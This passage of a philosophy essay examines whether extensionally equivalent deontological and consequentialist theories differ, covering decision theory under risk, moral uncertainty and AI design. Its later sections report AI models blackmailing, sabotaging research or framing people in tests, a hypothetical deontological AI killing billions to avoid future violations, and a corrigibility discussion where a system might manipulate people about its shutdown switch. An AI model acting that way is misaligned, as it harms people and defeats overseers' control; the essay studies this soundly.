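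She might get the amounts from her theory's account of how strong different reasons are. Or she might start with a few gambles she is confident about and work out which scale fits them. In that case she has supplied some of the verdicts herself, but decision theory still lets her derive answers about many complicated gambles from a few judgments about simple ones, and find judgments that are inconsistent with each other.

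A scale isn't always enough, because standard decision theory requires people to choose the best option and so leaves no room for agent-centred options. Lazar concluded that he had to change the decision rule as well as the values. Suppose each stranger has only a 60% chance of getting relief from an opioid tablet. Giving both tablets away would produce an expected 12 units of relief and keeping them would produce 10, so maximizing expected value would require the owner to give them away. If we instead calculate expected value separately on the two rankings of Schefflerian utilitarianism, giving the tablets away scores 12 against 0 on relief for others, and keeping them scores 100 against 12 on the adjusted total, so both acts are permitted. In *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, Lazar and Graham defend a similar latitude for lesser evils. They argue that when wronging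 someone is justified because it prevents something worse, it is often permissible but not required.

How much can expected value represent? Oddie and Milne's theorem of 1991, to which Nair was replying, suggests that it can represent almost anything. For nearly any deontic verdicts, we can find values for outcomes that make the right acts the ones with the highest expected value. Finding them is a matter of solving simultaneous equations. Suppose the train gives Abe a 90% chance of arriving and walking gives him a 20% chance, and that some perverse theory requires him to walk. Let *x* be the value of his arriving and *y* the value of his not arriving. We can choose any expected values that put walking first, such as 0 for the train and 7 for walking:

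0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 0

0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 7.

The solution is *x* = −1 and *y* = 9. The perverse theory now maximizes expected "value", but only because missing an appointment has a higher value than keeping it. This illustrates Nair's complaint that such a ranking needn't have anything to do with goodness.

If the same few outcomes recur in different gambles, there may be no solution. Suppose a cautious theory that gives special weight to certainty requires Abe to take a sure late arrival over a 90% chance of arriving on time, but a 45% chance of arriving on time over a 50% chance of arriving late. If not arriving has a value of 0, the first verdict requires the value of arriving late to be more than 0.9 times that of arriving on time, and the second requires it to be less. A consequentializer can avoid this conflict by saying that failing to arrive is worse when Abe has passed up a certainty.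 But if she may always redescribe outcomes to include the risks the agent took, her counterpart is again just a list of verdicts.

S. Andrew Schroeder worries instead that the borrowed framework distorts what it represents. Colyvan, Cox and Steele ask how a deontologist would rank an act that might satisfy an obligation and might be morally neutral. Schroeder replies that for some Kantians the question makes no sense. They evaluate an act by its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts, and the maxim either satisfies the obligation or doesn't, whatever happens afterwards. This is a fair reply on behalf of those Kantians, but it doesn't help someone who thinks that promises are binding and can't remember whether she made one.

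Schroeder's evidence that the distortion matters in practice comes from health economics. Cost-effectiveness analysis ranks health programmes by their total benefit for the money, and economists can adjust the total to reflect who receives the benefit. In 1996 Christopher Murray considered such an adjustment for the disability-adjusted life year, a standard measure of population health. He cited much evidence that people care about distribution, but left the adjustment out because the evidence conflicted. Schroeder thinks the simplest consequentialist version had become the default, so anyone who wanted to add a deontological concern had the burden of proof.

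### Absolute prohibitions

A consequentializer can copy an absolute prohibition by treating violations as infinitely bad or by giving the prohibition lexical priority. The first method fails under risk, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, but the first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance, and the third a tiny chance, say one in ten million. If a death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity, so the doctor may choose any of them.

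By the same arithmetic, you may not drive to the pharmacy for a friend with a headache, because you might kill someone on the way. Colyvan, Cox and Steele's model also assigns *plus* infinity to fulfilling an absolute duty. Tarsney points out that if every option has some chance of fulfilling a duty and some chance of violating one, every expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

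Lexical priority gives a better answer in the drug case. Each act gets a pair of numbers, its expected deaths and expected headaches, and deaths take priority. The drugs score (0.2, 0), (0.01, 0) and (0.0000001, 0), so the doctor must choose the third. But driving to the pharmacy scores (0.0000001, 0) and staying at home scores (0, 1), so you must still let your friend suffer.

Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that it is generally impossible to replace the pairs with single numbers that decision theory could handle in the usual way. Suppose a single scale represented the pairs. For every probability *p* of a death, (*p*, 0) ranks above (*p*, 1), so there is a gap between their numbers on the scale. The gaps for different values of *p* can't overlap, because any difference in *p* outweighs every difference in headaches. So there would be a separate gap for each real number between 0 and 1. But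 every gap contains a fraction, and there are more real numbers than fractions, so there can't be that many gaps.

When the first number only counts promises that Abe will certainly break, it has to be a whole number and the problem disappears. Let *n* be that number and *d* the badness of everything else. Then

−*Wn* − *d*/(1 + *d*)

reproduces the lexical ranking for any *W* of at least 1, since *d*/(1 + *d*) gets closer and closer to 1 without reaching it. No amount of other harm is as bad as one broken promise. Yet the choice of *W* makes a great difference under risk. Suppose Abe can prevent harm with a badness of 9, which counts as 0.9 on this scale, only by running a risk of breaking a promise.

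| Theory | 5% risk of breaking the promise | 50% risk of breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1 | Run the risk (0.05 against 0.9) | Run the risk (0.5 against 0.9) |
| *W* = 10 | Run the risk (0.5 against 0.9) | Don't (5 against 0.9) |
| Lexical pairs | Don't | Don't |

All three theories give an absolute prohibition when Abe knows what will happen. In *Axiological absolutism and risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutists can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory. One way to try this is to put a ceiling on the scale of badness, but then each extra victim counts for less than the one before. Raising *d* from 9 to 99, for example, adds only 0.09 to the badness.

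In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) thinks absolutists have three options, which he illustrates with the rule that we must never punish an innocent person. If the rule forbids any risk of doing so, we can't punish anyone. If it applies only when we are certain that the defendant is innocent, it will almost never apply. The remaining option is to forbid punishment when the risk is above some limit and judge it by its consequences when the risk is lower.

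The limit might be very low. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that absolutists can give enough guidance under risk if we may ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. Suppose we ignore risks below one in five million, which makes the drive to the pharmacy permissible. Martin Smith imagines ten million painkillers, ten of them poisoned, and asks whether you may give one to your friend. If "my friend takes a poisoned pill" is a single outcome, its probability is one in a million and you may not give the pill. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in ten million, and you may ignore all ten. The verdict shouldn't depend on how we count outcomes, so Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that would be abnormal enough, regardless of their probability.

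With a higher limit, Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, found a different problem. (This is Michael Smith.) Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting its skier. Your theory requires you to shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose, but absolutely forbids shooting one who is doing it by accident. Say the limit is a 10% risk of shooting an innocent skier, and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. You should shoot the first, and you should shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

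1 − 0.92² ≈ 15%,

so you must not shoot both.

Perhaps the limit applies to the total risk a person runs, so that after you shoot the first skier you may no longer shoot the second. Huemer objects that this would shut down the courts. Suppose the limit is 10% and juries convict only when the chance of innocence is below one in ten thousand. If the chance is just under that in each case, the total risk passes 10% after roughly a thousand convictions. If we count each juror's risks separately, two jurors at the same trial could need different standards of proof because they had served on different juries before.

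Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply to Jackson and Smith that constraints protect individuals, so we shouldn't add up the risks to different people. On their view you may shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than an 8% risk of dying innocent. Huemer tests a rule of this kind with a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the cities faces only a 10% risk, so with a limit of 10%, the rule forbids shooting the man but permits destroying the city. I think this refutes the simple version of the rule, though adding a separate limit on the number of victims could avoid the problem.

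Another reply appeals to double effect. A bomber may not know whether he will kill civilians, but perhaps he can be sure that he doesn't *intend* to. Huemer answers that the problem remains whenever you intend to harm a particular person who may or may not be innocent, as in the skier case.

Any limit also looks arbitrary, because it is hard to see why a 28% risk should be forbidden if a 27% risk is fine. Tarsney tries to derive the limit from stochastic dominance. In his example, someone has tickets for a big game this afternoon but can't remember whether he promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house.

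| | He promised (50%) | He didn't promise (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | Fulfils an absolute duty | +5 |
| Go to the game | Violates an absolute duty | +20 |

Painting is certain to be at least as good as +5, while the game has only a 50% chance of being that good. The two options have the same chance of being at least as good as +20, because fulfilling a duty ranks above +20 and only painting can fulfil one. Painting therefore dominates, and it does so whenever the probability that he made the promise is at least 50%. Below 50%, the game has the better chance of reaching +20, so painting no longer dominates. If he also thinks there is a one-in-three chance that his team will lose and he will have a miserable afternoon, the threshold falls to 40%.

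Although the argument needs only a ranking, verdicts about known outcomes aren't enough to supply it. The argument relies on ranking "he promised, and paints the house" above "he didn't promise, and enjoys the game". Nobody can choose between those two outcomes, because by the time of the game he has either promised or he hasn't. Brown would count it as a possible choice, but ordinary moral judgments don't cover it. If keeping a promise is neutral, so that painting is worth +5 either way, painting doesn't dominate even when the probability of a promise is 50%.

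Tarsney admits that a 50% limit seems much too lax for serious wrongs, since nobody thinks a judge may ignore a 49% chance that she is punishing an innocent person. He replies that dominance sets only a minimum standard, which other principles could make stricter. He doubts that an absolutist can fully meet the objection, because a limit that varies with the seriousness of the wrong pushes her towards ordinary expected value. Huemer recommends adopting expected value outright, so that if violating a duty has a finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of violating it has weight *p* × *W*. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology, but Ross could accept it.

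For the skiers, Tarsney proposes that we judge each simple choice separately and derive the verdict on shooting both from those verdicts. On this view, you should shoot both, even if you can do it with a single bullet. But if your only options are to shoot both or neither, there is just one choice to judge, its risk is 15%, and you must shoot neither. He concedes that this is extremely counterintuitive, but defends it because every other way to keep permission for small risks from adding up to permission for certain killings seems worse to him.

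His proposal is also a counterexample to the equivalence thesis, unlike the gambles that only added to the list of cases. When you can shoot either skier, both or neither, shooting both is right and shooting neither is wrong. When you can shoot only both or neither, the verdicts are reversed. This violates Brown's dominance condition, which concerns which acts stay wrong when the alternatives change and is unrelated to stochastic dominance. No ranking of the two acts, even an incomplete one, can produce both verdicts unless the description of an act's outcome includes which other shots were available.

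### When you are unsure which theory is true

People can also be uncertain about morality itself. Suppose you are 70% confident in a theory on which telling a certain lie has a value of +5, and 30% confident in a theory that forbids it. Both assign 0 to telling the truth. A popular proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness: multiply the value of an act on each theory by your confidence in that theory, and add up the results. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, writes it as

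EC(*A*) = Σ c*T*(*A*) · *P*(*T*),

where c*T*(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of act *A* on theory *T* and *P*(*T*) is your confidence in *T*. The second theory forbids the lie whether we score it at −10 or at −100, but the combined verdict changes.

| Score for the lie on the theory that forbids it | Expected choiceworthiness of lying | Expected choiceworthiness of telling the truth | You should |
|---|---|---|---|
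| −10 | 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 5 = 0.5 | 0 | Lie |
| −100 | 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 5 = −26.5 | 0 | Tell the truth |

Multiplying all the forbidding theory's scores by ten doesn't change its verdicts, even about gambles. Agreement on known outcomes left the gaps between outcomes undetermined, and agreement on every gamble still leaves the size of the unit undetermined. The two versions of the forbidding theory agree on every act and every gamble, so the change in the combined verdict doesn't refute extensional equivalence, and comparing more cases wouldn't reveal a disagreement between them. The combined verdict depends on how their scores compare with those of a rival theory, which the forbidding theory's own verdicts don't settle.

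Expected choiceworthiness is attractive because it is sensitive to the stakes. People wear seat belts although they will probably not crash, and someone who thinks eating meat is probably fine might still avoid it in case it is seriously wrong. But the same sensitivity means that a theory you barely believe can determine your decisions if its numbers are large enough. If the lie has a value of minus infinity under the theory that forbids it, expected choiceworthiness requires you to tell the truth even if you are 99.9% sure that the theory is false. And Makins points out that some moral views, such as the Ten Commandments, don't come with numbers.

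One response is to put every theory on a standard scale. Ted Lockhart proposed giving all theories equal stakes in each decision by making the distance between the best and worst options the same for every theory. The lie in the example is then as bad on the forbidding theory as it is good on the other, so you should lie, whichever score we started with. Sepielli (2006), reviewing Lockhart's book, objected that more may be at stake on one theory than on another. A theory on which the choice is trivial would get as much influence as one on which it is a matter of life and death.

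In his thesis, MacAskill develops an alternative called variance voting, which equalizes the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean). The two methods can give different results when there are three or more options.

| | Tell the truth | Say nothing | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory that forbids lying (35% confidence) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Theory that favours the lie (65% confidence) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

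Both theories have a range of 10, so Lockhart's method keeps their scores in the same proportion. Saying nothing has an expected score of 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 5 = 6.75, and lying has 0.65 × 10 = 6.5, so under this method you should say nothing. But the first theory's scores have a larger variance, because they are all at the extremes. Variance voting shrinks them relative to the second theory's scores, which gives lying a slightly higher expected score. A philosopher who normalizes doesn't have to choose a unit for each theory, but she does have to choose a method of normalizing, and she can't work out which one to use from the theories' verdicts.

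For theories that only rank options, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, borrow methods from voting theory, treating each theory somewhat like a voter. Tarsney's dominance argument also gives the same answer for −10 and −100. Telling the truth dominates only if you are at least 50% confident in the theory that forbids lying, so at 30% confidence, dominance doesn't rule out the lie. His approach needs less information than expected choiceworthiness, but it still requires deciding whether obeying the first theory ranks above gaining +5 on the second.

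Makins takes the numbers from the person choosing. He suggests asking how much you would want to tell the lie if the theory that forbids it were true. You might answer −10 and a more conscientious person −100, and both of you would be reasoning correctly. This makes the unit meaningful, but it also means people who care little about morality may discount moral risks.

A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory you think most likely. It avoids comparing scores, but what you should do can then depend on whether equivalent theories are the *same* theory. Suppose you are 40% confident in utilitarianism, 30% in a deontological theory and 30% in its consequentialist counterpart. Utilitarianism is the most likely, so under this rule you should break Abe's promise in his place, although you are 60% confident that doing so would be wrong. If the deontological theory and its counterpart are one theory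 stated in two ways, that theory has 60% of your confidence and you should keep the promise. Someone who accepts the rule could merge any theories that always agree, but she would then be grouping theories by their verdicts alone and ignoring the explanations that distinguish them.

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that how we compare rival theories should depend on everything they claim, including the claims that justify or explain the values they assign. Suppose a deontologist thinks that lying wrongs the person deceived in a way that no benefit to others can make up for, while a consequentialist thinks that a lie is just one bad feature of an outcome among many. Even if they agreed about every act and every gamble, we could have reason to give the lie a larger negative score on the deontologist's theory than on the consequentialist's when weighing either theory against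 utilitarianism.

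## Does it matter which version an AI system reasons with?

Suppose a developer wants an AI system to keep its own promises even when breaking one would stop other systems from breaking two. She could program it to rule out any act that breaks a promise, or to choose the outcome that the consequentialist counterpart ranks highest. If the two versions give the same verdict on every possible case, and the system applies them without mistakes, it will do the same things either way. Users couldn't tell from its behaviour which version she had installed, so she might as well choose whichever is easier to program.

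Programmers know many methods for putting names in alphabetical order, and all of them return the same list. But if we interrupt two programs that use different methods halfway through, we will usually get two different lists. Similarly, two moral theories that agree on every case may lead a real AI system to different verdicts, because it works from estimates, has limited time and learns from a finite number of examples.

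### Wrong estimates and too little time

The consequentialist version of an absolute constraint against breaking promises scores each outcome with two numbers, one for the agent's broken promises and one for all other harm. The first number has lexical priority. Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. It would break no promise on either route, but on one it would injure a passer-by.

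| | True score | Robot's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Route that injures a passer-by | (0, 9) | (0.0001, 9) |
| Harmless route | (0, 0) | (0.0002, 0) |

The robot takes the harmless route if it uses the true scores. But trained systems seldom produce an exact zero. If the robot uses the estimates in the table, it injures the passer-by, because a difference of 0.0001 in the first number outweighs any difference in the second.

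Suppose instead that the developer had programmed the constraint as a yes-or-no test. The robot discards any route it estimates will probably break a promise, then takes the least harmful route that remains. The tiny error doesn't affect its choice, so it takes the harmless route. The two versions choose the same route when the estimates are exact, but not when they are slightly off.

The yes-or-no version also leads to mistakes. It treats a 1% chance of breaking a promise the same as a 49% chance, while the pairs distinguish them. Which version works better depends on the errors the system tends to make, and we can't learn that from a proof that the two versions agree on every case.

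An AI system also has limited time to reason. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, thinks a morally aligned system needs rules it can apply efficiently, at least approximately. Even correct rules would be no help if applying them took a billion years and a galaxy's worth of computing material. A criterion of rightness doesn't also have to be a decision procedure, so a utilitarian developer could have her system follow simpler rules most of the time.

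Changing a theory's right-maker doesn't by itself make the theory easier to apply. A system that followed Kantianized utilitarianism would still have to calculate utility. A system that obeys a constraint against breaking promises can be faster, because it can check a list of its promises without predicting anyone's happiness. But a system that uses the constraint's consequentialist counterpart can check the same list, since it also compares broken promises before anything else.

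### A constraint and a penalty

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns to choose the ones that earn the most reward, a score the designer defines. A designer who wants to forbid something can either impose a constraint, so that the system chooses only among behaviours that satisfy it, or subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation.

Say a designer doesn't want a delivery robot to drive across playgrounds. In the town where she trains it, crossing the playground saves time worth 10 points, so she sets the penalty for crossing at 12 points. Then she sends the robot to a town where the detour is longer.

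| | Gain from crossing | Gain minus penalty | Robot with the penalty | Robot with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town | 10 | −2 | Goes round | Goes round |
| New town | 20 | 8 | **Crosses** | **Goes round** |

She couldn't tell the two robots apart by watching them in the training town because they agree on the cases she happened to try, which is the weakest grade of agreement. The penalty amounts to a moderate constraint, as in the theory on which Abe's own broken promise is five times as bad as anyone else's.

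We can work out exactly how the two are related with a method named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Suppose the designer tolerates crossing on a fraction *c* of trips. Let *v* be the gain from one crossing and *p* the fraction of trips on which the robot crosses. The robot should then make *vp* as large as possible while keeping *p* at or below *c*. Lagrange's method replaces this limit with a price λ for each crossing, and refunds the price of the crossings she tolerates:

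*vp* − λ(*p* − *c*) = (*v* − λ)*p* + λ*c*.

The robot can't change λ*c*, so its choice depends only on (*v* − λ)*p*. If λ is smaller than *v*, the robot scores highest by crossing on every trip, and if λ is larger, by never crossing. If λ equals *v*, every value of *p* gives the same score.

For a complete ban, any penalty above *v* therefore has the same effect as the constraint. A penalty of 12 is enough when *v* is 10, but in the new town it would have to be above 20. If the designer tolerates crossing on 1% of trips, only a penalty of exactly *v* makes 1% one of the best choices, and even then the robot has no reason to prefer 1% to 100%. She can have the training program raise the penalty λ when the robot crosses too often and lower it when the robot is more cautious than necessary. But *v* depends on the environment, so a penalty tuned in one town may be wrong in another.

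To be safe, she might set the penalty at a million points. But suppose each delivery is worth 5 points and carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that the robot will skid onto a playground. The expected penalty is then 10 points per trip, so the robot scores highest by staying in the garage. If she instead limits skids to one in 10,000 trips, the robot can go out whatever a delivery is worth.

She still has to choose a limit for the constraint, and a limit of zero would also keep the robot in the garage. But she probably has a better idea of how often she would tolerate a skid than of how much a violation could be worth in every town the robot might visit. Neither method helps if the robot doesn't recognize the new town's playground as a playground.

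### Behaviour that no reward can express

For some tasks, no adjustment to the reward can produce the right behaviour. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which are standard in reinforcement learning. These rewards can depend on the current situation, the act and the situation that follows, but not on anything earlier.

The designer might want the system to follow any one of several acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. Or she might have a ranking of policies, or of whole sequences of situations and acts. Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward captures some tasks of each kind.

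One of their examples is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction, as long as it is always the same one. A smaller case shows the problem. A car drives down two streets and may use either side, as long as it uses the same side in both. Let the rewards for driving on the left and right be *l*₁ and *r*₁ in the first street, and *l*₂ and *r*₂ in the second.

| | Left in the second street | Right in the second street |
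|---|---|---|
| **Left in the first street** | *l*₁ + *l*₂ (acceptable) | *l*₁ + *r*₂ |
| **Right in the first street** | *r*₁ + *l*₂ | *r*₁ + *r*₂ (acceptable) |

The two acceptable policies together earn *l*₁ + *l*₂ + *r*₁ + *r*₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, no choice of rewards can make each acceptable policy earn more than each unacceptable one.

She can solve the problem by adding the side the car used in the first street to the description of the second, and then rewarding a match. Consequentializers do much the same when they count an act or its alternatives as part of the act's outcome, as in the case of the polite guest and the cake.

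This solution creates a problem for engineers. Abel and colleagues point out that rewards that depend on the whole history may be a poor target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so fast. Twenty choices between two options produce more than a million. The car needs to remember only one fact, but a designer who doesn't know which facts will matter may need the system to store them all.

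Tasks that no reward can express aren't rare. Abel and colleagues devised an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a task or shows that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four situations and three possible actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward.

They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The designer then faces the playground problem again, because she has to know where the system will operate before she can choose its reward.

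Another of their examples concerns a situation that the system never reaches. Its behaviour there would not affect its score, so no reward can favour a policy that would behave well there over one that would behave badly. Extensionally equivalent theories, by contrast, must also agree about merely possible choices.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which a reward can express three further kinds of task. One kind is "modal" tasks, which concern what a system can do as well as what it does. For example, a designer might want a robot to explore a building while always being able to return to the entrance.

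### Does every system maximize something?

If a score can depend on the entire history, almost any behaviour maximizes some score. AI safety researchers have debated whether describing a system as a maximizer is therefore uninformative. Some of them expect very capable AI systems to act as if they were maximizing expected utility, because a system that didn't would waste resources by its own standards.

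Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, discusses an example of this kind of waste from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap her pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and so on. If she cares only about which pizza she ends up with, she is wasting money. But Byrnes points out that she might not care about the pizza and might just enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, in which case the money isn't wasted.

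Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that a system can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed, so this fact alone doesn't show that it will seek money, power or anything else. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch maximizes utility if we assign 1 to every moment at which it does what it in fact does and 0 to any moment at which it does something else. The same method turns any moral theory without dilemmas into a ranking.

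*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but asks when it is a good idea to model something as a utility maximizer. It clearly isn't for the twitching robot, because the utility function has to list every twitch, so we can't write it down until we know what the robot will do. For a chess program, the description "it tries to win" is short and predicts moves in positions nobody has seen before.

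Grace (2021) also disagrees with Shah, but in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* she claims a force rather than a guarantee. The strength of that force presumably depends on how people build the system. If they train it by scoring its results, a system that keeps returning to where it started will score badly, and training will tend to remove that behavior. We can then predict that the system will be goal-directed, but the prediction depends on the training as well as on a theorem about utility.

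Byrnes applies Shah's distinction to corrigibility. A corrigible AI system doesn't resist when people try to shut it down or change its goals, and it doesn't try to get them to shut it down either. Byrnes doubts that a system could be corrigible if it judged plans only by the state of the world after it had finished acting. He instead imagines a system that rates how well each plan fits two descriptions, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and then combines the ratings.

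The word "remain" is important because a system whose only goal was for people to end up in control could take control away from them now and give it back much later. As with Abe's promise, what happens along the way matters in itself.

One commenter replied that preferences about whole histories are still preferences about consequences, and are perhaps the purest form of consequentialism. This is partly a verbal dispute, like the one between philosophers who include the act in its outcome and those who don't. But the commenter also raised a practical problem. People want the system to shut down *because* someone presses the switch. If it merely prefers that pressing and shutting down go together, it may manipulate people into pressing the switch or not pressing it.

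Byrnes suggests that the system could take a weighted average of its two ratings. This would treat the loss of human control as a penalty, so a plan that produced enough paperclips might still get the highest score despite rating badly on control. In a later exchange about *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, a critic asked him to state the proposal mathematically, if only for a toy environment. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalize concepts like "the humans will remain in control". He said he had been rebutting an argument that the approach was doomed, and hadn't claimed to have a plan that would work.

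### Would a deontological system be safer?

D'Alessandro argues that a powerful AI system could be dangerous even if it followed a standard version of deontology. He sees why someone who worries about AI systems that pursue a goal regardless of the harm they cause might prefer one that follows deontological rules. Deontology is popular, logicians have developed formal systems for reasoning about duties, and many deontological theories have strong rules against harming people.

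Many deontologists think that our reasons not to harm people are much stronger than our reasons to benefit them. D'Alessandro describes how this could lead to the conclusion that nobody should have children. Procreation creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure. If causing that pain counts as harming the person, procreation is permissible only when the benefits are far greater than the harms, and for a typical life they may not be.

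A constraint applies to the agent's own acts, so a system that accepted this argument might only refuse to help people have children. But suppose its duty is to minimize the number of violations it commits over time, and it predicts that people will later use it to settle other galaxies, and so to help create 10²³ new beings. It may then have to kill or disable about 10¹⁰ people now to prevent them from using it that way.

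As in Raskolnikov's case, it matters whether the constraint is time-neutral or time-relative. Both kinds have defenders, so a developer can't tell whether a system will be safe just from knowing that its principles are deontological.

D'Alessandro argues that adding an overriding rule against seriously harming people would raise the familiar problems with absolute prohibitions under risk. He adds that if the rule forbids only acts that carry more than a certain risk of such harm, the system has no basis for choosing between two forbidden acts, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone.

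Here the consequentialist version may have an advantage, because a ranking of outcomes can also rank the outcomes of forbidden acts against each other. But a developer has to add that part of the ranking herself, because she can't derive it from verdicts that only sort acts into permitted and forbidden.

D'Alessandro also thinks that a person who discovered that her favourite theory permitted human extinction would probably take this as strong evidence against it, but that we can't rely on an AI system to do the same. His argument depends on developers being able to give a system whatever principles they choose, which is hard to do with today's systems.

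### The same examples, different principles

A language model learns how to behave largely from examples, and any finite set of examples fits more than one principle. Developers can also train it on text that sets out the principles. In January 2026, Anthropic published a text of this kind, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes in detail the values and behaviour that the company intends its Claude models to have.

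An earlier constitution for Claude focused on explicit principles and guardrails instead of judgment about particular situations, according to *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026). *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) likewise reports that Anthropic is moving away from a simple list of rules.

There is some evidence that explaining the reasons for a behaviour makes a difference. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used three tests in which a model has a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

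They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faces similar temptations and doesn't give in. Then they tried examples in which the assistant makes the same choice but says more about its ethical obligations. They produced these by instructing the model that wrote the responses to value things like honesty and established rules, then removing the instruction before training.

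| Training examples | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Good choices, with little ethical reasoning | 15% |
| Good choices, with more ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| A set nearly three times as large, with more ethical reasoning | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

In the examples for the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so they were much less like the tests. They also contained only about 1/28 as much text as the larger set in the row above. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

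These results suggest that a model can learn more from a good choice with an explanation than from the choice alone. They don't isolate the effect of the principles, because responses with more reasoning may have been better in other ways. "Reasoning" here means the explanation the assistant gives the user, not the process that produced its choice.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison that kept the examples identical and varied only the stated principles. They invented a world where AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. A dispatcher could pick the cheapest crews or follow a Charter, a set of rules that cover which crews are qualified and whose turn it is but don't mention cost.

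The researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Each set of documents contained 190 million tokens (short chunks of text). The researchers then trained all the models on the same 8,192 examples, in which the Charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew, and tested them on cases where the two favoured different crews.

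| | Share of choices that fit the principle in the documents | The same, after 2% of the examples favoured the other principle |
|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | 90% | 13% |
| Profit documents | 92% | 46% |

When the examples fit more than one principle, the documents determined which one the models applied to new cases. Models that had seen the same choices therefore applied different principles, much as the believer and the utilitarian would revise their verdicts differently after learning something new about God's will.

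But just 164 conflicting examples were enough to undo most of this effect in the models that had read about the Charter. Because those examples favour the cheapest crew, the profit principle fits all 8,192 examples, while the Charter fits only 98%. A learner looking for one rule that fits every example should therefore switch to the profit principle, which makes the result less surprising. It is still a problem for developers, because their training data is likely to contain a few mistakes.

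The conflicting examples also changed how much the models that had read about the Charter would give up to follow it. Before, they followed it at about the same rate even when they had to give up more, as if it were a constraint. Afterwards, they followed it less often as they had to give up more, as if breaking it carried a fixed penalty. They still endorsed the Charter in conversation about as often as before.

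Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would follow rules that the documents described but the later examples never demonstrated. The largest model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had read unrelated documents. In a smaller model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The improvement shrank when the documents described those rules without worked examples.

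The training method also mattered. When another model learned by imitating the ambiguous examples, reading about the Charter raised its rate of Charter-following by 34 percentage points. When it learned by reinforcement, without reasoning before it answered, the increase was only 8 points. A version that did reason first often mentioned the Charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Most of these results come from a single training run in one simple, invented setting, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

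The most reliable way to teach the Charter was to include examples in which it disagreed with the lowest price. With enough of these, models learned the demonstrated rules fully even if they had never read about the Charter. A developer can use this method for any two principles that disagree somewhere. But if two moral theories agree on every possible case, no such examples exist. The developer could then teach a model one theory instead of the other only by telling it why acts are right, and she couldn't check whether it had learned the intended one from its judgments of permissibility alone.

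## Does it matter which version an AI system gives as its explanation?

Suppose Abe asks an AI system whether he may break his promise if doing so would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. The system says no, and Abe asks why. It could answer that he gave his word, or that the outcome in which he breaks his promise is worse relative to him. If the theories behind these answers agree on every case, Abe should do the same thing whichever answer he hears. But the choice of answer may still matter if he wants to understand the verdict or argue with it.

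### What makes an act right, and what caused the answer

Abe's "why?" could be a request for a normative explanation of what makes it wrong to break the promise, or for a causal explanation of what led the system to answer as it did. The same explanation can be correct as an answer to the first question and wrong as an answer to the second. For example, a doctor might correctly say that you should take a drug because it lowers blood pressure, although she recommended it because the manufacturer bought her lunch.

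Suppose the deontologist is right, and breaking the promise is wrong because Abe gave his word. The system answers "Don't break the promise", and it may have reached that answer by checking a list of promises or by comparing ranked outcomes.

| How the system reached its answer | Explanation it gives | Right about what makes the act wrong? | Right about what caused the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
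| Checked a list of promises | "You gave your word" | Yes | Yes |
| Checked a list of promises | "The outcome would be worse relative to you" | No | No |
| Compared ranked outcomes | "You gave your word" | Yes | Only partly |
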